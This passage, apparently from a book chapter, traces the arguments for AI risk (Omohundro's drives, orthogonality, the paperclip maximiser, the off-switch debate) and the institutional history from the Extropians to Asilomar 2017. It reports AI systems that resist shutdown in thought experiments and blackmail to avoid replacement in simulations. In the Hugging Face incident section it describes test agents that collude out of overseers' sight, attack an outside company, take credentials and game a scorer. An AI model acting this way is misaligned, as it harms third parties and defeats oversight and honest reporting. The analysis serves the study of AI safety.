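Something like the first half of Scriven's test took place at Google. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer there, said publicly that he believed LaMDA, a chatbot system Google was developing, was sentient. In conversations he published, LaMDA's answers described it as a person and mentioned a fear of being switched off. Google said its review had found no evidence of sentience. It put Lemoine on leave and later dismissed him.

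LaMDA gave the answer that Scriven was looking for, but nobody had taught it not to lie. It had learned to produce sentences from huge amounts of writing by humans, who are conscious and often say so. A system trained this way would probably claim to have feelings whether or not it had any. Lemoine's claim also didn't require LaMDA to be superintelligent, or even especially capable, since a mouse is probably sentient and can't write.

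AI companies began to treat sentience as a separate question. In April 2025 Anthropic announced a research programme on "model welfare", which looks at whether AI models might have experiences or interests that deserve moral consideration. That August, it let two of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. The company said it was highly uncertain whether its models had any moral status, and presented the measure as a precaution with little downside.

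In the same month, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, warned about AI that only seems conscious. He thought companies could build such systems within two or three years using existing techniques. He saw no evidence that current models were conscious, but he feared that many people would come to believe AI was conscious and campaign for AI rights. He wanted companies to avoid designing systems that seem conscious.

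Anthropic wanted to avoid neglecting a being that can suffer, while Suleyman wanted to avoid granting rights to a tool. Without Chalmers's consciousness meter, nobody can be sure of avoiding both mistakes. Suleyman's warning also complicates Russell's slogan, since belief in machine consciousness could change laws and make people reluctant to switch a system off. But the machine's behaviour would have this effect whether or not the machine was conscious.

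In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that nobody knows whether AI models are conscious. An opinion article in Fair Observer cites this right after Elon Musk's claim that 2026 is the year of the singularity, then suggests that the most decisive moment in human history is arriving. Amodei's uncertainty is not evidence for that. In Good's and Chalmers's accounts, whether an intelligence explosion has begun depends on how much AI systems contribute to building better ones. Anthropic can roughly measure that contribution without knowing whether Claude is conscious.

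## Danger without malice: goals in place of feelings

The argument left out consciousness, so it also left out hatred, ambition and the fear of death, at least as feelings. Writers in the 2010s who thought superintelligence was dangerous attributed the danger to a machine's goals instead.

They used "goal" to mean only an outcome that a system's choices tend to bring about. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* gives the example of a heat-seeking missile, whose flight is most simply explained by a goal of hitting a target.

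More precisely, a goal is an outcome that a system keeps bringing about as circumstances change, by different means if necessary. A guided missile has a goal in this sense because it turns when its target turns. A car reliably produces exhaust fumes, but that isn't its goal, because a car with a blocked exhaust pipe doesn't switch to another way of producing them.

The argument also distinguishes final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which are steps towards them. If the final goal is to change a light bulb, fetching a ladder is an instrumental goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, notes that Bostrom's book never seems to define "final goal", although much of his case depends on the idea.

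### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a harmless goal doesn't make a system harmless. His example was a robot built only to play chess. In a talk the same year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that without very careful design the robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

He assumes that the robot chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal, and that it can foresee the effects of those actions, including effects on itself. It doesn't matter to him whether engineers build it from neural networks or theorem provers. From these assumptions he derives several tendencies, which he calls drives:

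- The robot improves itself, because a change that makes it learn faster will help in every later game.
- It makes its preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, spending money and never ending up better off.
- It protects its goal. If someone gave a book-loving system the goal of burning books, the system would go on to destroy what it now preserves.
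- It protects itself, because it can't play chess when it is switched off.
- It acquires resources. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, mentions computing power, and money for chess books and tutors.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the point about self-protection, but that adults at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, and shouted objections to it.

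His conclusion is more modest than the word "sociopath" suggests. He defines drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so designers may be able to counteract them. He also gives exceptions, such as a robot whose goal is defined as a high number in its internal count of wins. That robot can raise the number and stop playing chess. Defining the goal as actual wins avoids this failure.

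Responsible Intelligent Systems, in *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), objects that a program's goal has meaning only within the space of options it searches. This is true of Deep Blue, which considered only chess moves and so could not have defended its power supply, however well it played. But Omohundro was writing about systems that can plan in the wider world. Eden likewise points out that the argument covers only certain kinds of AI, such as self-improving systems that maximise a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by its desirability.

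### Any goal at any level of intelligence

Omohundro's argument leaves open what final goals an intelligent machine would have. One might hope that great intelligence would bring kindness with it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, rejected that hope with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph. His reasoning comes to this:

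1. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.
2. That skill can serve any final goal.
3. Having more of it need not give a system beliefs that change its final goal.
4. Therefore, a system could be extremely intelligent and have almost any final goal.

The third premise is the most open to dispute. Bostrom supports it with David Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate anyone without some desire, but he doesn't need Hume to be right. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine might be an excellent planner and still lack what it needs to fully understand them.

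He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan the rest of his week very well.

Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a machine whose goal was to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis concerns only which machines are possible, not which ones developers will build. A benevolent superintelligence is as possible as a harmful one, so the thesis alone is no reason for alarm.

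Bostrom's case for alarm also depends on the claim that it is probably easier to build a machine that only calculates the digits of pi than one that has human values. This was a reasonable guess when people expected programmers to write the values out by hand. Developers now train models on huge amounts of human writing, which contains a lot of information about what people value. A model can learn that information without acting on it, but its goals are hardly chosen at random from all possible goals.

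### Means that suit almost any end

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, generalises Omohundro's drives. Some means make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations. A sufficiently intelligent agent will probably recognise these means, and it will use them when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Many intelligent agents with very different final goals will therefore probably pursue some of the same instrumental goals.

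Nick Bostrom lists five goals that would help an AI achieve a wide range of final goals: preserving itself, keeping its final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology, and acquiring resources. He avoids calling these "drives" because the word suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Most people file tax returns to stay out of trouble, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

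Each item on the list has exceptions. Software can copy itself, so the survival of any one copy may hardly matter. An agent might change its own goals so that others can trust its promises. More intelligence isn't always worth the resources it takes. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with powerful rivals may lose more than it gains by grabbing resources.

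The thesis is therefore a claim about what is likely, without an estimate of how likely. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that artificial agents will tend to seek power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. Without such a proof, the case depends on how many goals and situations make power useful, and nobody has a good way to count them.

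### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom's most famous example combines the two theses. In a 2003 paper he imagined well-meaning programmers who make a mistake and build a superintelligence whose top goal is manufacturing paperclips. One can follow the disaster step by step:

| Step | What happens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Programmers give a system the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible | The goal |
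| 2 | The system runs its factory well, and its owners are pleased | Ordinary capability |
| 3 | It finds that more intelligence, money and machinery would mean more paperclips, and acquires them | Greater capability |
| 4 | It finds that people might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and stops them | Greater capability, and no value on honesty or human control |
| 5 | It takes over farmland and cities for their metal, energy and space | Superhuman capability, and no value on human life |
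| 6 | It turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories | A goal with no upper limit |

The machine lacks human values from the start, but this makes no visible difference until the fourth step. Until then, it treats people well because doing so helps it make paperclips. Bostrom concludes that an agent may cooperate only because cooperation serves its goal, and stop as soon as the situation changes. A machine's record of good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave once it has much more power.

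Limiting the goal helps less than one might expect. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be quite certain that it counted correctly, so it keeps checking. If checking carries no penalty, it can continue forever and keep acquiring resources to do so.

But even a tiny penalty for each check can stop this. Suppose the agent starts with a one-in-a-thousand doubt and each check removes 90 per cent of the remaining doubt. The first check improves its chance of success by 0.0009, the second by 0.00009, and so on. If the penalty for each check is equivalent to a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the agent will stop after three. The 32-paperclip example shows that a modest goal doesn't guarantee modest behaviour, but it also suggests that the fix may sometimes be easy.

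The paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, illustrates how a catastrophe could follow from a goal that has nothing to do with harming anyone. Paperclips make this clear because readers won't suspect the machine of malice. The example is not a prediction that a company will build such a machine.

### Indifference and its limits

In his 2016 review of the debate, Eden concluded that nearly all careful accounts of the singularity attribute the risk to an AI's indifference rather than malevolence, though he based this on his reading of the literature, not a count of papers. He compares the machines to people, who keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave pigs. Hunters wiped out the sea mink without meaning to. The Future of Life Institute makes the same point with the example of an anthill on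 the site of a new hydroelectric dam.

These comparisons explain how a powerful agent can do terrible harm without hostility. Eden also suggests that the wider the gap in intelligence, the more indifferent the superior being may be. The orthogonality thesis does not support this, since it implies that we cannot infer from an intelligence gap how much one side cares for the other. Humans also protect many animals far less intelligent than themselves.

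Eden includes a subtler failure, in which the machine tries to help but doesn't understand what people care about. It might conclude that the best thing for everyone would be a permanent supply of hallucinogenic drugs. "Indifference" is an odd word for this, because the machine is trying to do good. The paperclip maximiser and the drug dispenser both have goals that differ from what people want.

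### Pinker and LeCun on the urge to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation. In his view, human intelligence comes with a desire for dominance because it evolved through natural selection, which is competitive, and engineers have no reason to build that desire into a machine.

Bostrom could accept all of this. Pinker's point that intelligence doesn't determine goals is close to the orthogonality thesis, and Bostrom also warns against expecting human passions in machines. Pinker's argument rules out dominance as a final goal that arises by itself, but not control as a means to some other goal, which instrumental convergence predicts.

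Pinker also thought it absurd that a machine could be brilliant enough to take over the world yet stupid enough to misunderstand its instructions. But the paperclip maximiser could understand exactly what its programmers had meant and still make paperclips, because its goal is to make paperclips, not to carry out their intentions.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador similarly argued that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate. Stuart Russell challenged LeCun in a public online discussion, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

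Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, but the robot has a button that would switch off the human. If fetching the coffee earns a reward of 1 and the human has a probability p of stopping the robot, the robot can expect 1 − p if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing the button is better whenever p is above zero, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct.

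Zador replied that humans would retaliate. If pressing the button brings a probability r that the robot will fail anyway, pressing is worth 1 − r, which is better than not pressing only when p is greater than r. LeCun answered that designers would add a safeguard. If harming a person carries a penalty h, pressing is worth 1 − h. If h is 1 or more, the robot never gains by harming the human, since the coffee is only worth 1.

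So LeCun is right that a simple penalty term removes the behaviour in Russell's example. But the penalty covers only the harm that the designers thought of. The robot could instead make its off switch unreachable. Zador suggested this as a harmless alternative, but Russell said it was one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid. The threat of retaliation also works best against weak machines, because r falls as the robot becomes more capable.

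LeCun pointed out that Facebook had replaced objectives that caused problems, such as maximising clicks. Russell took this as proof that competent people do put the wrong objective into a powerful system. Both are right, and Facebook's correction worked because its software couldn't resist being changed. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the discussion, said that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept such a risk. He also worried that someone might unleash a dangerous system out of greed, a possibility neither side had discussed much. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, a later assessment, doubts that people significantly changed their minds.

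### Two senses of intelligence

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a more philosophical objection in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021). The case for existential risk depends on machines becoming superintelligent and escaping human control, and on the orthogonality thesis, which allows those machines to have terrible goals. Müller and Cannon argue that the conclusion doesn't follow because the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The first involves general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and reject them. The orthogonality thesis involves only instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given goal.

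The best reply is to use the instrumental sense of intelligence throughout. Good's feedback loop needs machines that are skilled at designing machines, and designing a chip doesn't require reconsidering the purpose of life. Outwitting people might require a detailed understanding of human ethics, but a machine could have that understanding without acting on it, as a historian can understand a religion without believing in it.

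This reply limits the evidence that can be used to argue for an intelligence explosion. Someone who uses the narrow sense throughout can't point to everything that human intelligence has achieved, because people may have achieved some of it by questioning their goals. The objection doesn't refute the case for risk, but it does mean that they have to argue that means-ends reasoning is enough on its own to produce the explosion.

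### Services instead of an agent

Both Bostrom and Omohundro imagine a single agent with a goal of its own. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. One service might translate documents while others design circuits or check the designs. Together they could automate AI research and reach superhuman performance in every field without any single agent having plans for the world.

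Drexler's account weakens the link between superintelligence and instrumental convergence, since a service that finishes in ten minutes would gain little by protecting itself or collecting resources. He claimed that people wouldn't need agents to get the benefits of advanced AI, not that nobody could build them.

The usual reply is that customers will want agents anyway, because directing thousands of separate services is hard work. AI companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. But the companies also run many copies of these agents at once on separate assignments, which is closer to Drexler's account than to Bostrom's single superintelligence.

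### The Hugging Face incident

Until recently, most evidence for these arguments came from thought experiments. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported that models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail in simulated companies when this was the only way to avoid being replaced. The scenarios were artificial, and critics could reasonably doubt that models would behave similarly in normal use.

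In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of computer-security skills, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and some of their tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, conclude that the main motive for the attack seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents were looking for a way to get passing marks on tasks they couldn't do, and they expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended method. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up that check.

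This is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom described. The assignment didn't involve harming Hugging Face, and the attack was a means to something else. In a shorter summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. He says their other reasons for joining included getting shared infrastructure and login credentials, which fits Bostrom's prediction about resources. Pursuing a score instead of the task also resembles the robot raising its own count of wins.

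In their written reasoning, the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but most of the active ones joined anyway. Knowing what people value didn't stop them, which counts against Pinker's hope that a clever enough machine would do what people meant, and against LeCun's view that only incompetent designers would leave out the necessary safeguards. Drexler's limited tasks didn't prevent the attack either, because agents with separate assignments began to work together.

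Other details fit the older theory less well. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Omohundro's self-protecting chess robot would not do that unless it cared about other robots' games. Wijk and colleagues found a general inclination to help "peers", which neither of Bostrom's theses predicts. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report posted on the forum LessWrong, one agent decided not to take part and called the activity malicious. It is hard to name a single final goal that would explain all of this.

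These agents were not superintelligent either. The incident shows that instrumental reasoning can lead current systems to harm outsiders, but it can't show that a more capable system would resist all human control. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot", which is a judgement about where the trend leads. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. The incident was therefore not unique, but nobody can calculate a rate from those 44 cases without knowing how many times agents ran without trouble.

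The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI to read the records. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. If training had rewarded high scores regardless of how the agents got them, the attack may have come from a learned habit of chasing scores rather than a plan that any sufficiently intelligent agent would make. Better training might remove such a habit, but if Bostrom is right, the incentive to make such a plan would remain.

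## How "the singularity" became "superintelligence": people and institutions, 1990 to 2017

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who did most to develop the argument about dangerous goals, belonged to the same email discussion list in the late 1990s. The Extropy Institute in California ran the list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. By 2017 the list's speculations about superhuman machines had become a research subject with an institute at Oxford, a multimillion-dollar grant programme and supporters among leading AI researchers, though few of those supporters called it the singularity.

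### Extropians and singularitarians

Max More, the Extropy Institute's president, shared the humanists' trust in reason and progress, but also wanted to use science to challenge human limits. In *The Extropian Principles* (1998), he defined "extropy" as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. His principles included seeking "an indefinite lifespan". According to *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Extropians hoped to end disease, suffering and even death through genetic modification, nanotechnology or uploading. They wanted someone to build an artificial superintelligence to help them do this.

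Yudkowsky was a teenager when he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996. *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), a review article by Ben Goertzel, quotes the essay's opening, a short version of the speed explosion. Goertzel is an AI researcher who once directed research at Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky used the computing speeds of the day, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power to arrive at 2021, then added, "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner." He has since repudiated parts of the essay.

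Another Extropian, Mark Plus, had coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept. Yudkowsky asked Plus for the word and redefined it to mean an activist. In April 1999 a post headed *LIST: Singularitarians* invited Extropians to apply for a separate, more specialised list. Applicants the organiser didn't know had to send a planned first post, a reason the organiser should beg them to join, or other information about themselves.

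A year later, in *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky defined a Singularitarian as "a friend of the Singularity". The definition included people who thought of the singularity as accelerating technology rather than greater-than-human intelligence, and could even include an AI. When someone on the Extropians list suggested "Eliezerarians" as a better name for believers, Yudkowsky replied that this was not a cult and that he had no authority over anyone.

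### An institute to build the machine

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute, now called MIRI, says its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly in an early notice to supporters, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, that its long-term purpose was "to directly implement" the Singularity.

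In the same notice he mentioned work on "Friendly AI", meaning designs for a machine with benevolent goals, and plans to promote it to other AI projects. Within about eight months of founding the institute, he began to worry that high intelligence would not automatically bring benevolence, but he didn't immediately want to stop. Goertzel had the impression that Yudkowsky hoped to build a reliably friendly machine before anyone else built an unfriendly one, and often heard admirers say that Yudkowsky might be the only person alive smart enough to do it.

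As the problem came to look harder, Yudkowsky spent more time on human reasoning and its errors. His blog posts led to the community site LessWrong, and the institute's rationality training became a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. Goertzel had his own AGI project and disagreed with the institute about the danger, so he was not a neutral observer of its early mood. But MIRI's history, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces, also describes a shift from speeding up AI to making it safe.

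### An institute at Oxford

Bostrom found the Extropian list in 1996, as a graduate student in London. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1997, according to Khatchadourian, or in 1998, according to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter about him. The association was less libertarian and more academic than the Extropy Institute. In 2002, in the Journal of Evolution and Technology (formerly the Journal of Transhumanism), he introduced the term "existential risk" for threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

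In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford with money from James Martin, a futurist and technology millionaire. Anders Sandberg, another former member of the Extropian list, joined him there. Until Oxford closed it in 2024, the institute gave the subject a university affiliation, which a mailing list could not provide.

Bostrom's work on existential risk also gave philanthropists a reason to fund such research. In one calculation reported by Khatchadourian, Bostrom assumes a 1 per cent chance of a future in which vast numbers of digital minds flourish. Reducing an existential threat by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent would then be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives today.

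A billionth of a billionth of one per cent is 10⁻²⁰, and a hundred billion times a billion lives is 10²⁰ lives. The calculation therefore needs a future with at least 10⁴² lives:

10⁴² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10²⁰

Khatchadourian mentions only "trillions" of minds. With a trillion, the tiny reduction in risk would be worth one ten-billionth of a life. The calculation depends almost entirely on how many minds the future could hold, so a donor who doubts the larger number has little reason to accept the result. But if the risk is high enough to threaten people alive now, the case for working to prevent extinction doesn't need such numbers.

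### The Summit and the new name

Between 2006 and 2012, the Singularity Institute reached its largest public audiences through an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. The conference's topics included AI, robotics, brain-computer interfaces and regenerative medicine. Attendees would have heard about both dangerous machines and living longer under the name "singularity".

People who used the word "singularity" but disagreed with Kurzweil risked being taken for his followers. The science writer John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 and later admitted, in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that it went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. The confusion got worse in 2009, when Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis opened Singularity University at a NASA research centre in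 Silicon Valley to prepare future leaders for accelerating technological change.

Singularity University acquired the Summit in December 2012. As part of the deal, the Singularity Institute agreed to change its name so people would not confuse the two organisations. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

MIRI (2013) gave several reasons for choosing that name. In its market research, researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also said an organisation should have a general name, as university departments do, because its activities might change. "MIRI" was easy to spell and pronounce, and it suited the institute's growing interest in technical research. MIRI added that the Center for Applied Rationality had taken over the rationality work, which left MIRI with research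 alone.

The agreement with Singularity University forced the name change, and worries about how the name sounded influenced the choice of a replacement. MIRI didn't say the idea of a singularity was wrong. It told supporters that its mission remained the same, "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". That was true of its recent work, but its original goal had been to make such intelligence arrive sooner. Today MIRI wants all AI development to stop until researchers know how to make superhuman AI safe.

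The institute began to change its activities before it changed its name. In November 2012 it held a week-long mathematics workshop with four participants: Yudkowsky, two people from Google and Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley. When it launched a new website in February 2013, MIRI described its recent shift away from "movement-building". *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an independent chronology, credits much of this change to Luke Muehlhauser, who was executive director from 2011 to 2015 and also improved relations with academic AI researchers.

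With the sale of the conference, Singularity University kept the word "singularity" and the interest in exponential technology, while MIRI kept working on the problem of controlling a superintelligent machine.

### Philosophers take up the subject

Chalmers has written that an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit prompted him to think harder about the subject. His resulting 2010 paper set out the intelligence explosion as an argument with numbered premises. He remarked that until then most of the discussion had been on internet forums, in popular books and at Singularity Institute workshops. He suspected that academics had stayed away because the idea seemed so speculative.

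In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published the paper, printed the 26 commentaries on it. The contributors included Kurzweil, Hanson, Hutter and Bostrom, as well as philosophers who had never belonged to the movement, such as Daniel Dennett. The commentators were far from agreeing with Chalmers, but they now had premises to argue about and could say which ones they thought were false.

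The academic publisher Springer released *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart, in hardcover in 2013. The editors followed many of the chapters with a short reply by someone else. For example, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both of the Singularity Institute, made the case for an intelligence explosion, and Hanson replied. Sceptics wrote the last part of the book, which includes Theodore Modis's "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen".

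The vocabulary was already changing. One part of the book is titled "A Singularity of Artificial Superintelligence" and another "A Singularity of Posthuman Superintelligence". The editors still treated the singularity as the subject and superintelligence as its cause.

### Bostrom's book and its reviewers

Bostrom dropped the word "singularity" a year later. Early in *Superintelligence*, he explains that people have used it confusedly, in many senses, and that it has acquired "techno-utopian connotations" with little relevance to his argument.

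Bostrom's book about AI began, according to Khatchadourian, as one chapter of a much broader manuscript on existential risks, which also had chapters on subjects such as bioengineering and nanotechnology. The AI chapter kept growing until Bostrom moved it to a separate file. He told Khatchadourian that "cranks" had traditionally occupied the subject, and that academics avoided it because they didn't want to be associated with "flaky, crackpot type of things". In an interview, *Letter from Utopia*, he said two of his aims were to draw attention to how important and dangerous successful AI research could be, and to make some progress on the problem.

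Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller and won public support from Hawking, Musk and Gates, but academic reviewers were more qualified in their praise. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, called it by far the best work on the subject. He wrote that readers had previously relied mostly on conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and books by journalists. He thought Bostrom had demolished what the book calls the "null hypothesis", that nobody needs to take the future risks of AI seriously yet.

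Brundage did not think that Bostrom had settled whether an intelligence explosion would happen. He cited Hanson's objection that innovation is too scattered for one project to get far ahead, and two others. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence of a strong relationship between spending on a technology and how fast it improves, which makes it doubtful that a machine's own efforts would dramatically speed up its improvement. Yoshua Bengio suspected that AI might hit some kind of wall because of exponentially growing complexity, which might also explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent even though their brains are bigger than ours.

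These doubts are compatible with Brundage's praise, because someone can think an intelligence explosion is unlikely but still worth studying if the damage would be large enough. Brundage's more practical complaint was that Bostrom's final chapters offered few concrete suggestions. For instance, Bostrom wanted AI projects to cooperate but didn't explain how to get competing companies to do so.

Goertzel was less impressed, though he agreed with Bostrom that superintelligence was possible. One of his headings reads "Scratch the surface of Bostrom, find Yudkowsky". He thought Yudkowsky had already published every big idea in the book, and that Bostrom had rewritten them for "the sober, buttoned-down grown-up world". In his opinion, Chalmers had done the same with Vinge's and Kurzweil's ideas.

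This is only partly fair to Bostrom, who had been writing about superintelligence since 1997, before the Singularity Institute existed. The two men had read the same mailing list and later discussed their work with each other, so it would be hard to tell who had which idea first. But Khatchadourian also thinks the book's main contribution was to treat other people's scattered ideas rigorously. A reader who had dismissed those ideas when they appeared on a blog might accept them from an Oxford philosopher, even if the arguments were no stronger.

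Goertzel's main objection was that Bostrom argues only that an outcome is possible but lets readers come away believing it is probable. He read Bostrom's answer in the chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" as only "maybe", and noted that the book has no matching chapter asking whether the default outcome is utopia. He also quoted Bostrom's claim that a "broad spectrum" of intelligent agents would pursue certain instrumental goals, and asked whether this meant 10 per cent, 90 per cent or 0.01 per cent.

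He was right that Bostrom gives no figure. People deciding whether to fund safety research don't need a precise one, since even a small chance of extinction might justify the money, but they would want a better estimate before deciding whether to ban AI. Much of the later disagreement about the book came from readers who used it to decide whether AI should be banned.

### Two meetings, six years apart

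AI researchers had looked at the subject once before and found little to worry about. In early 2009, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, arranged a meeting at Asilomar, a California conference centre. He chose it because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of genetic engineering. One group considered long-term outcomes, including an intelligence explosion. Most participants were sceptical and worried that discussing it might cause unnecessary alarm. Bart Selman, who helped run the panel, told Khatchadourian that the attitude had been "it's all academic—it's not going to happen."

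In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded the year before, held a private conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, legal scholars and people who worked on AI safety, groups that seldom met. Tegmark recalled that somebody had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fights, but that people were ready to listen to one another by the time Bostrom's session began.

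Bostrom's book, published six months earlier, only partly explains the change of mood. From about 2010, large datasets and cheap video-game processors had made neural networks work far better than most researchers expected. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that it would take at least another twenty years of research for machines to describe what was in a picture. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio replied that the system didn't understand what it saw, and he may well have been right. Even so, researchers who had seen several forecasts fail in this way had a reason to listen to Bostrom apart from his philosophical arguments.

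After the conference, many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The letter described intelligence as, roughly, the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences, and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It did not mention the singularity, superintelligence or extinction, although a longer accompanying paper on research priorities discussed an intelligence explosion. A researcher could sign the letter out of concern about driverless cars or faulty software, so the signatures don't show how many researchers agreed with Bostrom.

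That same month Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants. Khatchadourian writes that academics applied for the money instead of mocking Musk. Bostrom's institute helped evaluate the proposals, and Brundage reports that $1.5 million of the gift went to a centre that Bostrom led. A small group of people was now involved in making the argument, assessing the research and receiving the grants, though this does not mean that anyone judged his own application.

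### OpenAI, concrete problems and Asilomar again

In December 2015 Musk, the investor Sam Altman and a group of researchers announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that would develop AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". Altman had recommended Bostrom's book on his blog earlier that year. The plan resembled the Singularity Institute's original one, in which people who worried about dangerous AI would try to build safe AI themselves. Unlike the institute, OpenAI had well-known machine-learning researchers and pledges of $1 billion.

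*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned the worry into something that a graduate student could work on. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others, including Christiano from the 2012 workshop, wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Their running example was a cleaning robot:

- **Side effects.** It knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer.
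- **Reward hacking.** Its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** Its owner can't check every decision it makes, so it needs to learn from a few checks.
- **Safe exploration.** It should try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** It learned to clean offices, and some of what it learned may be dangerous in a factory.

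The first two problems are small versions of ones that Omohundro and Bostrom had raised about far more powerful machines. Amodei and his colleagues acknowledged the connection but thought they didn't need to bring in extreme scenarios involving superintelligence, which could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Leaving those scenarios out made the paper easier for machine-learning researchers to accept, but it also left open whether a fix that works on a cleaning robot would work on a system able to anticipate the fix.

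The Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in January 2017. It adopted 23 principles there, each supported by at least 90 per cent of the participants. Most concerned matters such as privacy, transparency and responsibility, but five dealt with the longer term. One required that systems able to improve or copy themselves rapidly "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". AI researchers who met at Asilomar eight years earlier had mostly doubted that an intelligence explosion was worth their attention.

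The last principle was that superintelligence should be developed only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals and for the benefit of all humanity "rather than one state or organization". Apart from the quoted phrase, it closely follows the "common good principle" in Bostrom's book. Brundage had already doubted that Bostrom's principle represented much progress, since people had long asked engineers to consider society's values.

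### What changed in the wording

| Year | Text | What its writers wanted |
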